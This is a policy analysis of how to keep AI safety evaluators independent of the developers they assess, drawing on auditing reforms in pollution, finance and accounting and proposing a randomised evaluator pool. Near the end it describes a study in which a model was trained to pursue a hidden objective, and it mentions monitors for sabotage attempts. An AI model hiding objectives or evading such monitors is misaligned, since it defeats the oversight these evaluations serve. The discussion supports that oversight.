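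Cooling-off periods reduce the temptation of a job at a developer but don't remove it. Suppose a researcher could earn $300,000 a year more at a developer and expects to stay five years. A one-year wait cuts the total gain from $1.5 million to $1.2 million. OpenAI's protocols for its embedded assessors cover both conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. A long wait may also deter talented people from joining the evaluator, because it limits their next job.

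### How to tell whether evaluators are softening

If free access, friendships and job prospects capture evaluators, their verdicts should become milder shortly before a developer decides whether to renew their access or hire their staff.

Transluce's pilot will be an early chance to look for this kind of capture. The pilot runs for six weeks from early December, so it will end in mid-January, just as Transluce and OpenAI are due to arrange the broader assessment. Transluce will therefore publish its report on the pilot when it has an unusually strong reason to avoid criticizing OpenAI. If its next report is much more critical of the same tests, and the tests haven't got worse, readers should suspect that the first report was too lenient.

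METR's record at Anthropic doesn't show softening so far. In May METR found the company's evidence on automated research inadequate, and in November it judged that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed its early-warning threshold. But METR's staff began working inside Anthropic only in August, so that contact has had little time to affect its judgments.

Comparing an evaluator with its own past would also miss the bias if the evaluator was too friendly from the beginning, because it would have no stricter earlier verdicts. Gyges worries most about this problem, and objects to calling METR's position capture, arguing that METR was never independent. Only a comparison with another evaluator would reveal the bias, which is how Cornaggia and colleagues detected it in credit ratings.

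OpenAI's four pilots won't allow much comparison between assessors, because each has a different task. Apollo and METR will both look for misaligned behaviour, but in different material. A more useful comparison would be for a developer to give two evaluators the same records and let neither see the other's draft. The open letter calls for something close to this, that evaluators be free to explain where they disagree with each other.

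METR's work at both Anthropic and OpenAI offers another way to test Gyges's suspicion about donors. If donors with a stake in Anthropic influence METR, we would expect it to judge OpenAI more strictly than Anthropic on similar evidence. Equal severity would count against the suspicion, but METR could still be too close to both companies.

With so few evaluators, chance could easily look like capture. If each report is as likely to be milder than the previous one as harsher, a single evaluator will soften before a renewal half the time by chance. Five evaluators would all do so about 3% of the time. Researchers could gather data on five evaluators within a few years if evaluators published when they began negotiating each renewal and when a staff member started talking to a developer about a job.

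## Which safeguards have changed what intermediaries report?

If evaluators published the dates of their renewal talks and job offers, outsiders could notice that a verdict had softened, but this wouldn't prevent the softening. Regulators in other fields have tried to prevent it by changing who chooses and pays the intermediary, what it must disclose and who checks its work. Researchers have measured how several of these changes affected the reports.

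### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The strongest test took place in factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state has required many highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures emissions and reports to the state's pollution regulator. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit one plant for more than three years running, and could lose their certificates for false reports. But the plants chose and paid them, and both plants and auditors told researchers that $200 or $300 could buy a report.

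Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to try a different system for two years (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). They randomly assigned 233 of the 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions to the new system and left the other 240 in the old one.

In the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid all auditors the same fee from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings had matched the repeats. The more accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

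Late in the second year, the colleges made the same surprise checks on plants in the old system. Auditors there had reported 7% of readings for airborne particles as above the legal limit, but the colleges found 59% above it. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings in the old system falsely showed that a plant complied. The new system cut that by about 80%, to roughly 5%.

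Many audit firms worked under both the old and new systems, so this result can't be due to more honest auditors choosing to join the new one. The same firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit when they worked under the new rules. They evidently knew how to measure pollution and did so when it was in their financial interest.

Six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower among plants in the new system than among those in the old one. A few extremely dirty plants in the old system account for part of that gap, and limiting their influence reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, since most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which the regulator punished most severely. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off water or electricity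 to about a tenth of the plants. An honest report on an AI developer would have less effect if nobody acted on it, and Casper and colleagues found no documented response to most of the serious findings they traced.

Nobody knows which part of the package had the largest effect, because 473 plants were too few for the researchers to test each part separately. They also doubted that some parts would work alone. For example, if plants still chose their auditors, an auditor with a reputation for leniency would get more work, even with occasional repeat checks.

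Two comparisons suggest that accuracy bonuses and surprise checks each improved reporting, though both are weaker evidence than the main result. Reported pollution in the new system rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation relative to the old system when the bonuses began, but the researchers didn't randomise their timing. Firms that had recently had a surprise check also reported more accurately at plants in the old system, where they had not expected one, but this evidence was tentative.

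The fee probably mattered too. Plants in the old system paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper one cost around 40,000 at a typical textile plant. Some auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported. A regulator of AI verifiers could check whether they charge less than it would cost to run the tests they report.

Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment in 2015. When Duflo and colleagues published their results, they knew of no other enacted reform that had fundamentally changed third-party auditors' incentives. Most of the other evidence therefore concerns milder remedies.

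### Disclosing conflicts of interest

Disclosing conflicts of interest is the easiest remedy to adopt, but it can make advice more biased. In an experiment reported by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore in 2005, volunteers who had briefly seen a jar of coins guessed its value with advice from others who had examined it closely. Advisers suggested about $16 on average when they earned more for accurate guesses, and about $20 when they earned more for high guesses. When they also had to disclose this conflict, they suggested about $24.

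The people guessing discounted the advice more after the disclosure, but by less than the $4 the advisers had added. They earned less than people who knew nothing about the conflict. Cain and colleagues suggested that some advisers exaggerated to offset the discount they expected, and that others felt free to exaggerate once they had given a warning.

The volunteers were strangers with little money at stake and no reputation to protect, so the result may not apply to professional evaluators. Later work by Sunita Sah and Loewenstein found that when advisers could refuse a conflict of interest, having to disclose it led most of them to refuse, and their advice improved.

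This suggests that disclosure is likely to reduce an evaluator's avoidable conflicts more than its unavoidable ones. An evaluator embarrassed about accepting free tokens for its own research could pay for them, but it would still need access to the developer's unreleased models. Telling readers about that dependence doesn't help them work out how far to discount the evaluator's verdict.

### Separating analysts from bankers

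In April 2003, ten Wall Street banks agreed to pay about $1.4 billion to settle charges that their analysts had favoured banking clients. They also agreed to stop basing analysts' pay on banking revenue, to keep analysts out of meetings where bankers sought business, and to supply clients with independent research for five years. Two more banks joined in 2004.

Recommendations did become less optimistic around this time. Brad Barber and colleagues found that "buy" ratings fell from 74% to 42% of the total between mid-2000 and June 2003. But share prices had also fallen a long way, and a 2002 rule had made every broker publish how many of its ratings were buys, holds and sells.

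A study by Ohad Kadan and colleagues found that, after the reforms, analysts whose banks had underwritten a company's shares were no longer more likely than others to recommend buying them. They were still more reluctant to recommend selling. Recommendations overall also became less informative, so investors gained less than the fall in optimism might suggest.

In 2017 Shane Corwin, Stephannie Larocque and Mike Stegemoller compared the banks that had settled with large banks that hadn't. The bias towards banking clients fell substantially at the banks that settled but persisted at the others, although the new industry rules applied to both. This is good evidence that the settlement reduced the bias when the general rules alone did not. It doesn't show whether separating the departments was responsible, because those banks had also paid large fines, and prosecutors and reporters were watching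 them.

In December 2025 the SEC supported ending the settlement's remaining restrictions, saying that FINRA's rules for all brokers now covered the same conflicts. If Corwin and colleagues are right about those rules, some bias should return at the banks that settled. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, which led Anthropic's share sale, were among the original ten banks in the settlement, so their coverage of Anthropic will be an early place to look for that bias.

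An AI testing firm that also sells consulting could similarly separate its consultants from the people who write its reports. An evaluator such as METR can't use this safeguard, because it has no consulting department and its report writers themselves need access from developers.

### Inspecting the auditors

The PCAOB, the American audit overseer, has inspected accounting firms since 2003. Some foreign governments let it inspect local auditors of American-listed companies, and others didn't. Phillip Lamoreaux compared the two groups and found that auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weaknesses in its financial controls. Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett found that share prices responded more strongly to companies' earnings reports after inspections began, which suggests that investors trusted the numbers more.

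Inspection has not made audits reliably good. In 2023 the inspectors found that in 46% of the audits they examined, the firm hadn't gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. They mostly choose riskier audits, so the figure for all audits is probably lower.

People being inspected also have a strong reason to find out what inspectors will look at. Between 2015 and 2017, staff at the accounting firm KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits the PCAOB planned to inspect, partly from a PCAOB employee who hoped for a job at KPMG. They then improved the paperwork for some of those audits. In 2019, KPMG paid a $50 million penalty, which also covered cheating on training exams.

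PCAOB inspectors mainly review an auditor's files, whereas the colleges in Gujarat remeasured the pollution at the factory. Reviewing an AI evaluator's notes would show whether it followed its own method. Rerunning the tests could also show that the method missed something.

### Removing official reliance and raising liability

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required federal agencies to remove credit ratings from their rules and made it easier for investors to sue rating agencies. There was some reason to expect that removing ratings from the rules would help. Patrick Behr, Darren Kisgen and Jérôme Taillard found that Moody's grades became inflated after the SEC increased its reliance on ratings and restricted entry to the industry in 1975. Bonds rated afterwards did worse than earlier bonds with the same grade.

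But regulators who stop using one assessor have to find another. From 2009, American insurance regulators replaced ratings of mortgage securities with loss estimates that they bought from the asset managers PIMCO and BlackRock. Bo Becker, Marcus Opp and Farzad Saidi found that the new system nearly eliminated the capital that insurers had to hold against these securities. The insurers gained from a change the regulators had made to how a loss estimate translated into required capital, so the managers' estimates weren't necessarily biased.

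Raising rating agencies' liability also had an unwelcome effect. In 2015 Valentin Dimitrov, Darius Palia and Leo Tang compared corporate bond ratings before and after Dodd-Frank. After the law, the agencies gave lower ratings and issued more false warnings, meaning poor grades for bonds that didn't default. Their downgrades also moved bond prices less, which suggests that the downgrades contained less information. The agencies seem to have protected themselves by giving more pessimistic ratings, without becoming more accurate.

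The study has no comparison group exempt from the law, and it is hard to judge caution in the period after a financial crisis. But an AI evaluator that could be sued over any danger it missed would have a similar reason to rate every model as risky, and buyers would then learn little from a bad rating.

The part of the law that exposed rating agencies to the same liability as other experts when companies quoted their ratings in bond sale documents never took full effect. The agencies refused to let companies quote them, and sales of securities backed by car loans and similar debts stalled. Within days, the SEC waived its requirement that those securities' documents quote ratings, and it later extended the waiver indefinitely. When a market depends on a few firms, they can make a penalty unusable by refusing to work under it. A regulator with only two or three licensed AI verifiers could face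 the same problem.

### The Franken amendment

Congress came close to trying a system like Gujarat's for credit ratings. In May 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 for an amendment by Al Franken, a Democrat, and Roger Wicker, a Republican. It would have created a board, made up mostly of investors, to choose which agency gave each structured security its first rating. The board could have assigned agencies at random or rewarded those with good records. Issuers could not have chosen the first agency, but they could still have bought additional ratings.

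The rating agencies lobbied against the amendment. Other critics argued that investors might take an assigned rating as a government endorsement, and that an agency with guaranteed work would have less reason to do it well. In the final law, House and Senate negotiators replaced the board with an order for the SEC to study the idea. The SEC was supposed to set up such a system unless it found that an alternative would serve investors better.

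The SEC's December 2012 report described several options and recommended a public discussion. The SEC held one in 2013 but never created the board, so there is no evidence on whether it would have improved ratings. Its defeat mainly shows that companies can block an assignment system that would affect them.

The SEC had also tried a gentler rule, which made banks that arranged structured securities share their data with rating agencies they hadn't hired, so that those agencies could publish second opinions. Very few did, because they had little reason to do the work without a fee. An AI scheme that relies on second opinions will therefore have to pay for them.

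### AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard

On 4 December 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1, a standard that AI evaluators wrote for themselves, with a checklist for them to complete. According to Transluce's *Governance* page, Transluce founded and chairs the forum. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists seven other founding members, including METR, SecureBio and the institute where Brundage works, and notes that the European AI Office endorsed key provisions of the standard. METR's staff helped write the standard, according to METR's *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025).

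*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises the standard's conditions on access and resources. Evaluators must at least be able to send a model open-ended queries, and ideally can also examine its internals. They need enough time, and enough computing power to explore and repeat tests. They must control the scope and methods of the evaluation and how they present the results. The standard also covers transparency about methods.

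The independence provisions prohibit the developer from having organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and require the evaluator to disclose potential conflicts of interest. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman alleges that these provisions are full of loopholes. The table compares four of his allegations with the provisions' wording.

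| Alleged gap | What AEF-1 provides | How far the allegation holds |
|---|---|---|
| Past jobs, consulting and job offers | Asks whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work" for the developer or a direct competitor | The question misses all three, though the general duty to disclose potential conflicts could cover them |
| Competitors' stakes | Bars control by the developer under test, and requires disclosure of a competitor's equity stake | Readers would learn of the stake, but a competitor's control isn't expressly barred |
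| Family and friends | Requires disclosure of potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation | A sister's shares would count on an ordinary reading, but Bak-Coleman says no specific question asks about them |
| Donors with shares in AI companies | Bars control by the developer | A donor who owns shares in the developer isn't the developer, so this clause doesn't apply |

The first gap has already mattered, because one of the METR staff who assessed Anthropic before its share sale was discussing a job with the company at the time. METR correctly answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment. It evidently told readers more than that question required, since Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosures for the job talks. The case shows that the question is badly drafted and that a conscientious evaluator can go beyond it.

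Bak-Coleman also points to a researcher who left OpenAI for METR and then worked on the Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI. The report's AEF-1 checklist doesn't mention the earlier job. Readers would want to know about it, because a former employee could be too kind to old colleagues or too hard on them.

Goodfire, one of OpenAI's embedded assessors, received an investment from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it. Nothing public shows that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

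Medical research already has rules that would close much of the first two gaps. The journal PNAS asks about competing interests from the previous 48 months. American heart associations treat a tie to a competing manufacturer as relevant. A panel member with such a tie may join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations it affects. This voting rule would suit AI evaluation, where many of the people who understand a developer's systems have worked for a developer. An evaluator with such a tie could explain how OpenAI's monitoring works but not help decide whether it is adequate.

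The AI Evaluator Forum has moved towards stricter terms. Its September letter would bar embedded evaluators from being owned or governed by AI companies and from accepting any reward that depends on their findings. Neither the letter nor a longer checklist can remove the risk that an evaluator will soften a report to get invited back, which is Bak-Coleman's remaining complaint. Better disclosure would help specialists and may lead evaluators to drop conflicts they can avoid, but someone other than the developer has to choose future evaluators to remove the fear of losing access.

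### A pool of evaluators for AI

Two proposals would take at least part of that decision away from developers. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) recommends a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from companies that opt in, and assign auditors to audits. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that developers pay into a common fund, starting with members of the Frontier Model Forum, their industry body.

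An opt-in scheme would miss the developers with the most to hide, and if an industry body convened it, it would need rules to stop its founders from influencing where the money goes. A version closer to the Gujarat experiment would use a compulsory levy. The PCAOB is already funded this way, through compulsory fees from listed companies and brokers.

Suppose the law covers eight developers and requires two reviews of each per year. Each review takes six people four months, the same size as Apollo's pilot at OpenAI. At $400,000 per person per year, including overheads, staff cost $800,000 per review, and computing and travel bring the total to $1 million. All these prices are assumptions.

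| Item | Annual cost |
|---|---|
| 16 main reviews | $16 million |
| Full repeats of 4 reviews, chosen at random | $4 million |
| Running the pool, including security and conflict checks | $2 million |
| Total | $22 million |

The levy would cost the average developer $2.75 million a year. A company just large enough to need verification under the FRONTIER Act spends about $3.3 billion a year on AI, so the levy would cost it less than 0.1% of that.

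An office would admit qualified teams to a pool and publish the admission criteria. For each review, it would exclude teams with a conflict of interest and choose one of the rest at random to do the work for a fixed fee. After that team submitted its report, the office would decide at random whether a second team should repeat the review. The second team would work from the same records and a saved copy of the same model, because the developer might have changed the live version by then. It wouldn't see the first report until it had finished its own.

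In the earlier example, where developers choose among four verifiers, a verifier that reported a serious problem in full stood to lose 10% of its income on average because the client might leave. In the pool, it would lose nothing by reporting in full, so even a small chance of exposure should be enough to discourage softening findings. If the office repeats a quarter of reviews and a second team would notice a softened finding half the time, each softened review has a 12.5% chance of exposure. A team that softened six reviews over two years would have about a 55% chance of exposure at least once.

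The pool should also pay for computing, so that teams don't need free tokens from developers. Adan and colleagues studied twelve African evaluation projects and found that evaluators who designed an evaluation but didn't control the resources behind it were never more than partly independent. These projects differ greatly from tests inside a leading developer, but the dependence is similar.

### Where the pool would strain

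The first shortage would be of evaluators. Twenty reviews a year, including the repeats, would fully occupy seven six-person teams. Those 42 evaluators would outnumber the roughly 35 people Gyges counts at METR. Gujarat, by contrast, had more willing auditors than the experiment needed.

A small pool also makes random assignment easier to predict. Suppose that for one developer, two of the seven teams have financial ties to it, two lack the right expertise and one is busy, which leaves two. The developer then knows that one will do the review and the other any repeat, so it can cultivate both. Loosening the conflict rules would enlarge the pool, but it would also let in teams with financial ties to the developer, which would defeat the purpose of random assignment.

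Starting with only repeat reviews would require fewer people. Developers would keep choosing their main evaluators, and the office would send a second team to repeat a random quarter of the reviews, at a cost of about $4 million a year plus administration. But evaluators with a reputation for leniency would still attract work, which is why Duflo and colleagues thought repeat checks would be weak without random assignment. This version could at least produce the pairs of reviews researchers need to measure bias.

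Security requirements would shrink the pool of evaluators further. Tests that draw on classified knowledge about weapons require government clearance, which can take many months and is difficult for foreign researchers to get. The developer would also want to vet anyone who entered its buildings. If it kept the final say, as OpenAI has over Transluce's staff, it could remove strict evaluators one at a time. To prevent this, the office would have to do the vetting itself and let a developer object only for stated reasons that a third party could review.

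Rotation also loses knowledge. If a new team spends four weeks of a 17-week review learning how the developer works, that takes almost a quarter of its time. Keeping the same team for four consecutive reviews would reduce that share to about 6%, but it would give the team two years to become friendly with the staff. The old Gujarat rules capped assignments at three years with one plant, which plainly wasn't enough by itself. A longer assignment would be safer with a second team that arrives without those friendships.

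The difference from Gujarat that is hardest to overcome is that AI evaluators often have no agreed quantity to measure, whereas a second team can remeasure a chimney's smoke. Even a simple test can give different answers because the same input can produce different outputs by chance, as Fathom explains. Suppose an attack works 1% of the time and two teams each try it 1,000 times. A gap as wide as six successes for one team and 14 for the other would arise by chance about 9% of the time. If each team made 10,000 attempts, counts of 60 and 140 would almost certainly mean that the teams had tested different things or that one had made a mistake.

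OpenAI recommends that evaluation reports specify the claim a test was designed to check and give evidence that the result is valid, which would help a second team repeat the test. Apollo Research similarly proposes that embedded evaluators try to verify or refute particular safety claims by the developer. Two teams can check a claim that a monitor catches 95% of sabotage attempts of a certain kind, but whether they agree that the overall risk is "low" still depends on how they weigh the evidence.

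Bonuses for accuracy would be dangerous where nobody knows the right answer. If the office paid two teams for agreeing with each other, each would do best to report what it expected the other to report, usually the conventional view. An evaluator that reported something new and alarming would lose money. The office would do better to pay a flat fee and make both teams explain any disagreement in public.

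It could still test the teams' skill on problems with known answers. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical scheme in which an overseer secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. Anthropic's researchers did something similar in 2025, when they trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data succeeded, and the fourth, which could only query the model, failed.

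An office could run such a test every year and give more assignments to the teams that found the planted faults. Real faults may be subtler than planted ones, so a good score wouldn't prove that a team could find real ones. The test also measures only whether a team can find a fault, so the office would need the repeat reviews to catch a captured team that found one but described it gently.
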